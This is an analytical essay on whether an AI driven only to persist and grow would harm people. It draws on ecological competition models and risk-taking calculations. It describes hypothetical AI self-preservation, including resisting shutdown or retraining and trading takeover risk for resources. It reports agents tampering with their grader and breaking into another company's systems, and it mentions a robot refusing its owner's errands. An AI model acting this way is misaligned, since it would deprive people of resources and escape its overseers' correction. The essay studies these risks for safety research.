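# Would an AI that only wants to persist and grow be harmless?

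## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) asks how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, and one of its oldest disputes is about motive. The dangerous machines of fiction usually fear people, hate them or want to rule them, which suggests that a machine with none of these traits would leave humanity alone. Ecology, the study of how living things affect one another and their surroundings, offers a way to test this inference. Ecologists have spent a century studying populations that do little except survive and multiply, and have recorded what happens to neighbouring populations.

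The thought experiment involves an imaginary AI that can plan, trade, run machinery and obtain what it needs about as well as a large company can. It wants to go on existing, as one system or as a line of copies (the persistence drive), and to increase its size, number of copies or resources, with no stated upper limit (the growth drive). It wants nothing else for its own sake, and it neither likes nor dislikes people. "Wants" here means only that the system consistently chooses actions that bring something about. The argument does not depend on whether the system feels anything.

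The words "line of copies" matter because software can switch machines and make exact duplicates of itself. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the survival of one particular machine may therefore count for little. Such an AI would lose almost nothing if a single server were switched off, but it would not survive the deletion of every copy.

Two recent works come close to this thought experiment, but both assume an answer to its central question, whether the upkeep and growth of an indifferent machine would leave people worse off at all. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model "self-directed" AI that spends all its resources on copying itself, but they build the assumption that self-directed activity harms people into their equations for human population growth. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) likewise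 begins by treating survival-driven AI agents and people as two species competing for finite resources.

### The case for harmlessness

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun set out the reassuring view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that intelligence is a tool and no more produces a wish to dominate than horns do. In their view, people link the two because their own ancestors were violent primates among whom cleverness helped to win rank. People might not have made this link if they had descended from elephants, whose females live in close groups without clear hierarchies. They also argued that AI never had to develop a survival instinct because it did not go through natural selection. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that users' demands have shaped AI systems to be eager to please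 and to have no desire for power.

These arguments are hard to apply to the imaginary AI because both rest on the claim that AI has no survival drive, and the thought experiment assumes it has one. Zador and LeCun even trace the impulse to dominate to the survival instinct in their article's subtitle, and Heylighen attributes selfishness in animals to their long history of competing for resources. So anyone arguing that this AI would be harmless has to separate the desire to survive from the desire to dominate.

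Plants and bacteria seem to pursue survival and growth without any hostile intent. According to Heylighen, every living thing has a basic drive to survive, grow and reproduce. A thirsty plant sends its roots deeper, and a swimming bacterium changes direction when the food around it thins out. If these organisms can be said to want anything, they want the same things as the imaginary AI, yet nobody thinks an oak is hostile. People carry trillions of bacteria in their own bodies, mostly without harm and often with some benefit.

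A wish to survive might even make an AI timid. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), imagines a robot that can overheat when it works and whose skills fade when it doesn't. Such a robot would put its own survival ahead of its owner's errands. It might ask to put off a job until tomorrow, or refuse a trip to Mars because it is too risky. A war with humanity would presumably be riskier still. The strongest form of the intuition is therefore that the AI has no grudge against people, gains nothing from ruling them, and has good reason to avoid fights because it wants to survive.

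However, Di Paolo's robot has only half of the imaginary AI's motivation, because it tries to keep what it has but not to grow. The caution that makes it stay close to home is a poor guide to how a system that counts every additional machine as a gain would behave.

### Harm without malice

People have also done most of their harm to other species without malice. They have hated some animals, such as wolves, but farmers who have nothing against frogs still kill them by draining marshes to plant wheat.

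Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, list three ways in which one species drives another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing the climate or other conditions it lives in. None of these requires hostility, and the first and third do not require a brain. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and altered the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction that removed about three-quarters of all species. The comparison with harmless plants therefore holds only for individual plants, such as an oak in a park, and not for the plant kingdom as a whole.

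Richards and colleagues draw a comforting lesson from the same example. They use it to show that superior intelligence does not decide which species survives, and they hold that none of the three routes to extinction is open to AI as it stands. But if neither intelligence nor hostility decides survival, we can conclude very little from the absence of hostility. Indifference does not always lead to extinction either. House sparrows do well in cities full of people who never think about them. To predict whether one side will die out or thrive when the other is indifferent to it, we have to know what each side needs and how many of each there are.

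### Final goals, instrumental goals and two senses of "benign"

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. Most people want money instrumentally, to pay for things like rent and holidays, while a miser wants it for its own sake. Someone saving for a house can stop once she has bought it, but a miser has no such stopping point.

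The imaginary AI wants survival and resources for their own sake, as a miser wants money. Bostrom was mostly concerned with systems that have some unrelated final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, and seek survival and resources as means to it. The claim that most capable agents would do this is called instrumental convergence. The thought experiment does not depend on that claim, because it assumes from the start that the AI has both drives.

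"Harmless" can also mean two things. An AI is weakly benign if people survive, and strongly benign if they end up no worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose a new neighbour drills a deep well and the water table drops. If the families nearby can still pump enough to drink and cook, but have to give up their vegetable gardens and get nothing in return, the neighbour is weakly but not strongly benign.

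An AI would be harmless in the weak sense even if it left only ten thousand people alive on a reservation. Whether it is harmless in the strong sense depends on how the world with the AI compares to the world without it, including both the cheap medicines it provides and the electricity bills it drives up. Someone who calls an AI harmless in ordinary conversation surely means the strong sense, but much of the public argument is about extinction and so bears only on the weak one.

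### Terms from ecology

A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions that it needs and uses. A duck and a woodpecker can share a park because the duck feeds in the pond and the woodpecker on the tree trunks. Niches can also partly overlap. In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog essay written with the AI model Claude, Bardi gives the example of trees and grass, which both need sunlight. Trees usually win by shading the grass, but they cannot live above a certain height on a mountain, so the grass there does not have to compete with them for light.

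People and machines also need some of the same things. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* offers some hope on the grounds that people need oxygen and organic food, while machines do not. But growing food takes sunlit land, which solar panels also need. Bardi expects AI and people to compete for this land without fighting.

Carrying capacity, which ecologists write as K, is the population size at which growth stops when no competitor is present. If a pasture grows enough grass for forty sheep, K is forty. A smaller flock grows, and a larger one goes hungry and shrinks. K depends on the pasture and on how much each sheep eats, not on what the sheep want. An AI that wanted to grow without limit would therefore still have a carrying capacity, set by the power, chips and materials within its reach. Unlike sheep, it could raise that capacity by building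 power stations and chip factories.

Ecologists also distinguish two ways competitors do harm. In exploitation competition, one population harms another only by using up what it needs, as when colleagues who arrive early finish the office coffee before the others get any. In interference competition, it harms the other directly, by attack, poisoning or exclusion from a place, as when a colleague locks the kitchen door.

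An AI that bears people no ill will could still harm them through exploitation, which is a side effect of consuming resources. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew a comparison with the lost native mammals of South America. Moravec expected competing robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space and "incidentally" price people out of the necessities of life. People who worry about hostile machines mostly have interference in mind, and a promise that the AI bears no ill will sounds like a promise that it will not interfere. But an AI could also interfere without ill will, just as the mould that produces penicillin kills the bacteria around it.

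### Why outcomes count and intent does not

People reasonably judge their neighbours partly by motive, because a kind person is likely to behave well in situations that nobody foresaw. The thought experiment already stipulates that the AI is indifferent to people, so the open questions are what such a system would do and how that would affect them.

Learning that nobody intended a loss does little to help the person who suffers it. If Anyone Builds It's *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on a website that argues AI could be lethal, points out that a chess program can crush a player without feeling competitive. On this view, the danger comes from what an AI does to secure resources, whatever its reason for doing it. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* disputes that real AI systems would behave this way, but grants that the argument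 for a machine's self-preservation "requires no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all".

A basic population model is also practical because it has terms for numbers, growth rates and resources but none for motives. Ecologists can apply it to bacteria without deciding whether bacteria want anything, and it can describe copies of a program if they multiply and draw on limited resources.

Setting intent aside hides the fact that an agent that cared about people might avoid harming them even when this put it at a disadvantage. The imaginary AI would hold back only when that helped it persist or grow, so any protection people had would have to come from their circumstances.

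### No company sells this system

Developers train today's AI systems for other purposes, chiefly to be useful to the people who use them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, forbids them to pursue self-preservation, evasion of shutdown, or accumulation of computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves. The models may consider these things only as far as is strictly necessary to follow their instructions. A later OpenAI post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, still presents the section containing this rule as a public commitment.

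Training does not always produce the behaviour a company intends when it writes a rule. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This alarming behaviour seems to have been aimed at a good grade, and nothing in the account suggests that the agents valued survival or growth for their own sake.

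Researchers disagree about whether today's systems want to survive in any sense. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise it must survive to reach the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that a person sent for a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the resources in the world. Even if Hinton is right, the survival he describes is an instrumental goal.

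People also supply what these systems run on. Richards and colleagues point out that AI cannot maintain itself without energy, raw materials, chips and network infrastructure. Heylighen adds that an AI would stop if the electricity failed, and data centre staff would have to restart it. Some writers infer from this dependence that AI and people will become partners, an idea that goes back at least to Samuel Butler in 1863. The AI in the thought experiment may or may not depend on people in this way. The experiment tests an idea about motives and harm, and its premise that the AI wants only to persist and grow does not specify how the AI gets its power.

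The result of the test depends on how much the AI would take, whether it needs the same things as people, whether and for how long it needs people themselves, and whether anything limits it. An AI that settled into one data centre would affect people very differently from one that doubled in size every year. People and the AI would both need electricity and flat, sunny land, but people currently have little use for sunlight falling on empty space. The AI might also need people to mine its metals and repair its power lines, though perhaps only for a time. Rivals, a shortage of materials or enforceable laws might limit it, but an AI with a growth drive would have a reason to work around each of them.

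## How much a system that only wants to persist and grow would take

A system that only wanted to persist would need enough power, spare parts and protection to keep going, and might then leave everything else alone, but a system that wanted to grow would have a use for everything else too. How much either would take also depends on what has to persist or grow, which a phrase like "it just wants to survive and get bigger" doesn't specify.

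### What persists and what grows

Suppose first that the AI wants one particular program to keep running on the machines it is on now. It would guard those machines, stockpile parts and resist even an hour's shutdown for maintenance. A backup elsewhere would not count as the same system continuing. The AI's needs would be local and fairly steady.

If an AI wants its design to persist, meaning the file anyone could use to start it again, a disk in a vault would be enough. The disk draws no power and would cost people almost nothing to provide. Such an AI would have little reason to mind being shut down, but it would have reason to resist retraining, which alters the file.

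A line of running copies needs more than a disk, but it can take bigger risks because it survives as long as one copy does. If twenty copies each run a separate 50% risk of destruction, the chance of losing all twenty is about one in a million, so a risk that would be reckless for a single system hardly endangers the line. A copy might even delete itself for the sake of the others. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger in charge.

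Growth is just as ambiguous. An AI that counted copies would want each copy to be small, so that more of them fit into a data centre. One that counted computing power would want chips, along with the electricity, cooling water and land that people also use. One that counted matter would take the most, because soil, houses and human bodies are all matter. One that counted wealth would have the most reason to keep society working, because much wealth consists of shares, bonds and bank deposits, which are worth something only while companies, borrowers and courts keep functioning. But if it counted its share of the world's wealth instead of the amount, it would gain whenever anyone else lost some, so it would behave much like an enemy even if it disliked nobody.

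A drive to gain computing power may be the most likely of these to arise by accident. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an AI resembling today's language models could plausibly end up with many preferences about its own internal states, and fully satisfying them might require bigger computers.

### Surviving for a thousand years

A small calculation shows how much a pure persistence drive might ask for. Suppose an AI wants to be running in 1,000 years, and its risk of permanent failure in any one year is 1% divided by its resources, R. These are invented numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. The chance of surviving the whole period is then

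(1 − 0.01/R)^1000

With one unit of resources, the AI has about a 0.004% chance of lasting that long. Ten units raise the chance to 37%, a hundred to 90.5%, a thousand to 99.0% and ten thousand to 99.9%. Most of the gain comes from the first hundred units, and the next 9,900 add only about nine percentage points.

Trying to get more resources may be dangerous, for instance because people fight back. If an attempt has a risk q of destroying the AI, it is worthwhile only when (1 − q) times the new survival chance exceeds the old one. Going from 100 units to 1,000 is worth it only if the attempt adds less than about 8.6% risk of destruction, since 0.905/0.990 is about 0.914. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 is worth it only if the attempt adds less than about 0.9%.

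This system fits the reassuring intuition that an AI that wants to survive would be cautious, but only once it is well supplied. With a single unit, it is almost certain to fail to last a thousand years anyway, so it should accept a risk of up to 99.99% to reach ten units.

Keeping each unit "well supplied" could also take a lot of power. If each unit were a 100-megawatt data centre, 10,000 units would draw a terawatt, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates.

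The time horizon matters as much as the resources. In the formula, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on the number of years divided by R, so an AI that wants to last a million years is as badly off with 1,000 units as the first AI was with one. No fixed amount is enough for an AI that wants to last forever, because any constant yearly risk will eventually destroy it. Such an AI would have to keep growing, which makes its drive to persist very like a drive to grow. If it could start with 100 units and double them every century, its chance of lasting forever would be about 98%.

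At the other extreme, an AI that cares mainly about the near future would take little risk to make itself safer. If a system with one unit values each year of existence 10% less than the year before, it would accept only about an 8% risk, even in exchange for perfect safety.

The formula also makes large systems look safer than they are. A bigger system is more likely to be attacked, and some dangers, such as a flaw that every copy shares, do not shrink as resources grow. Either would give the AI a reason to stop growing sooner.

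### Maximising size

An AI that maximises its expected size, meaning the average of its possible sizes weighted by their probabilities, would accept any risk of destruction below 90% for a chance to become ten times as large. At exactly 90%, the gamble has the same expected size as staying put. The AI applies the same rule at every scale, so it never becomes cautious.

Maximizing expected size is a poor way to stay alive. An AI with that goal would accept a gamble with an 89% chance of destruction and an 11% chance of growing tenfold. Its chance of surviving ten such gambles in a row would be about one in four billion, but it would still take them, because surviving would make it ten billion times larger, which raises its expected size to 2.6 times what it was. An AI that wants both to persist and to grow would have to trade one off against the other, and the description "it only wants to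 persist and grow" does not specify how much risk of destruction it would accept for a given amount of growth.

The rule changes if each further unit matters less than the one before. One way to model this is to have the AI value the logarithm of its size, so that each tenfold increase is worth about the same as the last. With a pure logarithm, total loss is infinitely bad, so the AI would refuse any gamble that might destroy it. If it instead values the logarithm of one plus its size, destruction has a value of zero, and the AI would accept some risk of it. The table gives the largest risk of destruction that each kind of AI would accept for a tenfold gain.

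| Resources | Survives 1,000 years | Values logarithm of size | Values expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 99.99% | 71% | 90% |
| 10 to 100 | 59% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8.6% | 33% | 90% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.9% | 25% | 90% |

The logarithmic AI slowly becomes more careful as it grows. With a billion units, it would still accept a 10% risk of losing everything for a chance to reach ten billion.

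Discounting the future deters an AI from slow projects much more than from fast ones. Suppose an AI adds up its size over all future years and counts each year 10% less than the one before. It would accept a 90% risk for an immediate tenfold gain, but only about a 4% risk if the gain took fifty years. Such an AI might never try to reach distant planets, but it would still want to seize the nearest power stations quickly.

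The value a system places on resources can also level off. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems towards the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. The value never exceeds 1, and the first $500 provides more than 99% of that limit. The AI would always prefer more money, but it would take very little risk to get it.

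The proposal's main example is an AI that gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it maximised expected resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it from trying. With the flattened curve, it would prefer a 51% chance of receiving about $394, or roughly ten cents a day, to attempting a takeover. Even if the curve were 10,000 times less bent, the amount would be about $3.94 million.

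Forethought stresses the upper limit because an AI without one would accept a gamble at any odds, however slim, if the prize were large enough. That is true mathematically, but a large enough prize may not exist. To risk everything on a 1% chance, the logarithmic AI with 100 units would have to stand to gain about 10^200 units, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. In practice, it would accept gambles with decent odds, which is still worrying.

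Under many kinds of risk aversion, copies of an AI that each face a separate gamble might agree that all of them should take it, because the total is predictable even when each result is not. But an AI with the flattened curve above that rejects one such gamble would reject any number of them. The amount needed to buy off all the copies still depends on what they care about. Ten cents a day in total is enough if each copy cares as much about payments to the others as about its own, but if each cares only about itself, every copy needs its own ten cents a day.

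Some evidence suggests that developers can train this sort of caution. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote first-person descriptions of an agent that avoids big gambles with money and computing power, then trained four open models to behave as if they had been given such a description. They compared these models with others trained directly on gambling questions. When they changed the format of the questions, the best description-trained versions of two models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the directly trained versions. On the other two models, direct training did as well or better, and one of the description-trained models became too cautious to take good bets. The gambles were all hypothetical, so a model that declined them might still take a real chance to gain power.

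Risk aversion also doesn't stop an AI from taking resources when doing so carries no risk. Every AI in the table would accept a tenfold gain with no risk. So would the ten-cent AI, because its curve keeps rising, though very slightly.

### Goals with a point of "enough"

Living things mostly want a certain amount of each thing they need. Being too hot is as bad for a body as being too cold, and a person who has drunk enough water stops drinking. Biologists call this homeostasis, the regulation of a quantity so that it stays within a range.

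Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed building machines on this principle. They argued that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal, as organisms do. They also argued that regulating its own bodily state might give a machine something like feelings and a reason to care about what it does. In effect, they recommended giving machines a drive to persist by keeping certain conditions steady, as the robot that avoids overheating does. This drive doesn't include a drive to grow.

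Roland Pihlakas (2025) argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that an AI would be safer if it had several targets and were penalised by the square of its distance from each. Missing a target by 20 units would then bring four times the penalty of missing it by 10, and overshooting would be penalised as much as falling short. The AI would gain most by working on whichever target it was furthest from, and would have nothing left to do once it had met them all. It would also have less reason to resist new instructions, because it would expect its targets to change.

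This works only if the AI counts excess as a harm. A goal of "at least 100 megawatts" can be fully met, but an AI that held a thousand would have no reason to give any back. If the goal were "about 100 megawatts", it would have a reason to give up the extra 900. Even then, an AI that uses 100 megawatts forever will eventually consume a vast amount of energy. Pihlakas accepts that daily needs can add up without limit over time, and that the need for money and for protection against future dangers may remain open-ended.

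An AI whose goals are easy to satisfy may also be easy to bargain with. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger and argues that they are dangerous mainly when an AI can best satisfy them by getting around its developers' control. An AI that wanted its design to persist might be content with a copy on a disk in a vault, provided it trusted the people who controlled the vault.

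However, giving a system a bounded goal does not guarantee bounded behaviour. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on simple tasks that lasted 100 steps, with ten runs of each. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity near a target, and both models largely managed this. In another, they had to keep two independent quantities near 100 each. They could add to either quantity but not subtract from it, so the right response to an excess was to wait.

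Here the models often failed, usually after a period of sensible behaviour. In one run GPT-4o-mini began adding 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and was adding 325 at a time by the end, which left that quantity almost 11,000 units above the target. The model received the numbers and the falling reward at every step. In a different task, which rewarded an even split between two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out balanced, but by the eleventh step it was putting everything into one of them and continued to do so until the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that failed this way usually did not recover.

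This is weak evidence of a hidden wish to grow. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest one possible explanation, that the models were copying the pattern of their own recent actions, and a habit of adding five more each time would produce the same numbers. Both models were also small and from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models now generally hold to their assigned goals under pressure, though many still drift when they take over from a weaker agent that has already drifted. The failures matter here mainly because they show that a system can take without limit even when neither its instructions nor its rewards call for it.

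### Making sure of a modest goal

Even if an AI wants only a limited amount of something, there may be no limit on what it will do to make sure of having it. Suppose an AI wants only to keep its battery between 40% and 60% charged. It could always improve its odds a little with a second power line, then a private power station, then guards for the station, then control over anyone who might attack the guards. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that, whatever its goals, an AI would prefer more reliable plans and would favour those that leave few relevant decisions to anyone else. This is instrumental convergence applied to a limited goal. The drive to persist is also limited in this sense, because the chance of survival cannot exceed 100%. Yet in the worked example, each tenfold increase in resources removes nine-tenths of the yearly risk without ever eliminating it.

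Pihlakas replies that safeguards should have diminishing returns too. An AI with several needs cannot spend all its time on safeguards, because its other needs would go out of range. The worked example partly supports him. With 10,000 units, the total remaining risk is 0.1%, so no further expansion is worth even a 0.1% chance of disaster.

The argument that the AI would stop expanding once the gains became tiny assumes that it has something else to do or something to fear. But it has no goals besides persisting and growing, and if people cannot resist it, expansion may carry almost no risk. It would then still have reason to pursue even a tiny improvement in its odds of survival. A built-in reluctance to work hard would not help much if the AI could write a second program without that reluctance. A designer could try to make the AI count the second program's excesses as its own, but that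 rule would be difficult to get right.

Forethought examines a related worry about its ten-cent AI, that it might want to take over simply to remove uncertainty. If the AI cares about the number of paperclips in the world and spends its wages on making them, even high wages would leave it very unsure of the final count, because the world is unpredictable. In an example where takeover would yield 1,000 extra paperclips, an AI in a predictable world would cooperate for enough money to make about 392.95 of them. Adding any amount of uncertainty raises that number only to about 393.18. The payment would soften the effect of bad luck, whereas a failed takeover would leave the AI with the bad luck and nothing to offset it.

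This calculation still assumes a 50% chance that a takeover succeeds and a 51% chance that the AI is paid. Some deal is possible whenever the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, but an AI almost certain of winning would have no reason to settle for wages.

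## How one growing population can starve another

An AI that takes a lot of resources harms people this way only if they need those resources and it leaves them too little. In the 1920s, the American scientist Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra independently developed equations for two populations competing for the same resources. The equations include only the size of each population as a variable and can be solved by hand.

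### From one population to two

*The logistic equation and a critique of the theory of natural selection* (Balciunas, 2007) builds the model up from simpler ones. The essay later rejects natural selection altogether, but the algebra it uses to build the model is standard.

A population with more of everything than it can use grows in proportion to its size:

dP/dt = rP

Here P is the size of the population, dP/dt is how fast it is changing, and r is the growth rate per head when nothing is scarce. If r is 0.01 a year, a town of 1,000 gains about ten people in the first year and slightly more each year after that.

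No place can support this forever, so the next step adds the carrying capacity, K:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

This is the logistic equation. The term in brackets is the share of the room that is still free. On the pasture with enough grass for forty sheep, a flock of ten leaves three-quarters of the room free, so its growth rate per sheep is three-quarters of the maximum.

Now suppose that people (H, for humans) share their surroundings with an AI (A). Each population's room fills up with its own members and also, to some degree, with the other's:

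dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + α_HA A)/K_H)

dA/dt = r_A A (1 − (A + α_AH H)/K_A)

K_H and K_A are the sizes that people and the AI would each reach alone. The competition coefficient α_HA is the effect of one unit of AI on people, relative to that of one more unit of people. If it is 0.05, twenty units of AI limit people's growth as much as one more unit of people would. The other coefficient, α_AH, is the effect of one unit of people on the AI.

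The units can be anything convenient. In the example below, one unit of people is a billion, and one unit of AI is a large, fixed amount of computing equipment plus the power stations and mines that supply it.

### Recovering from near extinction

The quickest way to find out whether people survive is to imagine that they have almost gone. H is then close to zero, and the AI has grown to K_A because hardly anyone is competing with it. With those values, the first equation gives people a growth rate per head of

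r_H (1 − α_HA K_A/K_H)

This growth rate is positive only if K_H is greater than α_HA × K_A. The few people left would then multiply, so the AI could never drive them extinct just by growing. Otherwise, even a handful of survivors would find too little to live on. Likewise, the AI can recover from small numbers if K_A is greater than α_AH × K_H.

Take K_H = 10, K_A = 100, α_HA = 0.05 and α_AH = 2. People can recover, because 10 is greater than 0.05 × 100, which is 5. The AI can recover too, because 100 is greater than 2 × 10. Since neither can eliminate the other, their numbers settle where both have stopped growing:

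H + 0.05A = 10

A + 2H = 100

The solution is H ≈ 5.6 and A ≈ 88.9, so the human population falls from ten billion to about 5.6 billion. This AI is benign in the weak sense, but it would be hard to call it benign in the strong sense unless it gave people something in return that the equations leave out.

The table shows what happens when the AI's carrying capacity or its effect on people changes and everything else stays the same.

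| K_A | α_HA | People settle at | AI settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 144.4 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 188.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |

People disappear once K_A reaches 200, because 0.05 × 200 = 10, which is their own carrying capacity. Only the AI's size has to change for this to happen. An AI that wants to grow would have a reason to keep raising K_A.

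People are much stronger competitors per unit than the AI here. One unit of people takes two units of room from the AI, while one unit of AI takes only a twentieth of a unit from people. People still die out when K_A is 1,000, because 1,000 units of AI together take 50 units of room from them.

The two tests allow four outcomes. If both populations can recover from rarity, they coexist, and if only one can, that one wins. If neither can, whichever is well established first keeps the other out. For example, if α_HA were 0.2 and α_AH were 20, a small AI population starting among ten billion people would die out, and so would a few people starting among 100 units of AI.

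All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for any AI. The model is also crude when applied to people. Birth rates in rich countries have fallen while food was plentiful, so scarcity is not what limits their populations today. The equations apply to a future in which something people need has become scarce enough to limit population. They include the number of people but not how well they live, so a fall to 5.6 billion could result from famine or from couples having fewer children.

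### No term for hostility

The equations have no term for motives, so an AI's attitude to people can affect the result only by changing a carrying capacity, a growth rate or a competition coefficient. An AI that cared about people might stay small, which would lower K_A, or avoid farmland, which would lower α_HA. But if an indifferent AI and a malicious one had the same numbers in the equations, the same number of people would survive.

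Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009) write in *Species competition* that this kind of competition arises whenever things grow by consuming the same finite resource. Their examples include rival technologies in a market and patterns of light in optical systems.

Affili (2021), in *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics*, had to modify the Lotka–Volterra equations to describe one population deliberately attacking another, adding quantities for how often the attacks happen and how well they work. In the modified model only one population survives, and it is not always the attacker. For some starting population sizes, no strategy of aggression lets the attacker win.

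However, the ordinary model can include some direct harm. A competition coefficient measures the whole effect of one population on another, so α_HA would be higher if the AI poisoned rivers as well as took water from them. A high coefficient therefore does not prove that people are harmed only through exploitation competition.

### Growth rates and the time it takes

Neither test for recovery contains a growth rate. In the equation for people, r_H multiplies the whole bracket, so it affects how quickly their numbers change but not whether they rise or fall. An AI with twice the growth rate would reach its final size sooner, but the table above would not change.

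Suppose the human population could grow by at most 1% a year and the AI adjusted its size almost at once. In the example where the two coexist, the human population would at first shrink by 0.4% a year. With K_A at 1,000, it would shrink by 4% to 5% a year, and the last person would die after about 570 years. With K_A at 100 and α_HA at 0.2, extinction would take more than 2,000 years. Real shortages can kill much faster than in the model, which ties the speed of decline to how fast people multiply in good times.

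Growth rates can affect which population wins in other cases. When neither population can recover from rarity, growing quickly early on can give one of them the lead it needs to win. Growth rate can also matter when carrying capacity depends on it. Reuman, Holt and Yvon-Durocher, in *A metabolic perspective on competition and body size reductions with warming*, use a version of the equations in which a population's carrying capacity is its growth rate divided by the strength of crowding. Doubling the growth rate then doubles the carrying capacity. If members of both populations all crowd each other equally, the population with the higher growth rate wins.

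### Competing for a single resource

A second model includes the resource itself. Let R be the amount of it that nobody is using yet, such as spare electricity. A population's growth rate per head is then

aR − m

where a is how much growth each free unit of the resource allows and m is the rate at which members of the population die or wear out. The population breaks even when aR equals m, so the lowest level at which it can maintain itself is

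R* = m/a

Suppose a is 0.01 and m is 0.02 for people, so their R* is 2. For the AI, suppose both are 0.05, so its R* is 1. When 10 units are free, the human population grows by 8% a year and the AI by 45%. As both expand, the free amount falls. At 2 units the human population stops growing, but the AI still grows by 5% a year, so the free amount keeps falling. At 1 unit the human population shrinks by 1% a year. Each death frees a little of the resource, which the AI uses to grow slightly, and the free amount drops back to 1.

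The AI in this example never takes anything people already have. It uses only unclaimed resources, but people need some of those to replace their own losses, and there are no longer enough.

Fast growth does not guarantee success. If the AI's hardware wore out three times as quickly, its m would be 0.15 and its R* would be 3. With 10 units free, it would still grow by 35% a year, more than four times as fast as people. But people could keep growing until only 2 units were free, and by then the AI would be shrinking by 5% a year.

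Volterra proved in 1928 that two populations cannot both last on one resource in this way unless they are exactly matched. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (Wang and Liu, 2019) gives the general argument. Both populations can hold steady only if the resource stays at the level where each breaks even, which is impossible if those levels differ. Ecologists extended the rule to several resources in the 1960s. At constant population sizes, the number of coexisting consumer species cannot exceed the number of resources.

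This makes R* more important than strength or intelligence in a contest over one resource. An AI could lower its R* by using more efficient chips or making them last longer. People could insulate their houses and waste less food, but a human body would still need a minimum number of calories. If the free resource fell below what people needed after cutting back as far as they could, they could not compete by using even less.

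The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann argued that living things as a whole compete chiefly for the usable energy that arrives as sunlight, because materials are plentiful in air, water and soil. Crops and solar panels both need sunlight.

### Do the coefficients stand for anything real?

A common objection to the Lotka–Volterra equations is that they leave out resources. You can't tell from the figure 0.05 whether an AI has taken land, water or power. Ecologists often estimate a coefficient by growing two populations together and fitting the curve afterwards, so it describes the contest more than it explains it. Reuman and colleagues say the basic model is "clearly not mechanistic enough" to work out fully what a change in temperature would do.

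In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two single-celled animals, *Paramecium caudatum* and *Stylonychia mytilus*, on bacteria in an oatmeal broth, an experiment he described in *The Struggle for Existence*. Each *Stylonychia* took up the room of 5.5 *Paramecium*, while each *Paramecium* took up the room of only 0.12 *Stylonychia*. When he switched to a denser broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* had the stronger effect instead. These figures, called competition coefficients, therefore depend on the conditions in which the species grow.

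But in the simplest cases a coefficient does have a clear meaning. Hening and Nguyen (2018), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle in Stochastic Environments*, note that the resource model turns into the Lotka–Volterra model if the free amount falls in a straight line as numbers rise. Suppose the total supply is S, each unit of people ties up q_H of it, and each unit of AI ties up q_A. Then

R = S − q_H H − q_A A

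Putting this into the growth rate aR − m and rearranging gives

K_H = (S − R*_H)/q_H and α_HA = q_A/q_H

The coefficient α_HA is the AI's per-unit use of the resource relative to people's. The test for whether people can recover, K_H > α_HA × K_A, reduces to R*_H < R*_A, so people survive only if they can live on less of the resource than the AI can.

When two populations compete for a single resource, α_HA and α_AH are reciprocals, so their product is exactly 1. In the worked example the product is only 0.1, so the populations must have partly different needs. Raising α_HA to 0.2 increases the product to only 0.4, but people still disappear. One population can therefore exclude another even when their needs only partly overlap, if the difference in their numbers is large enough.

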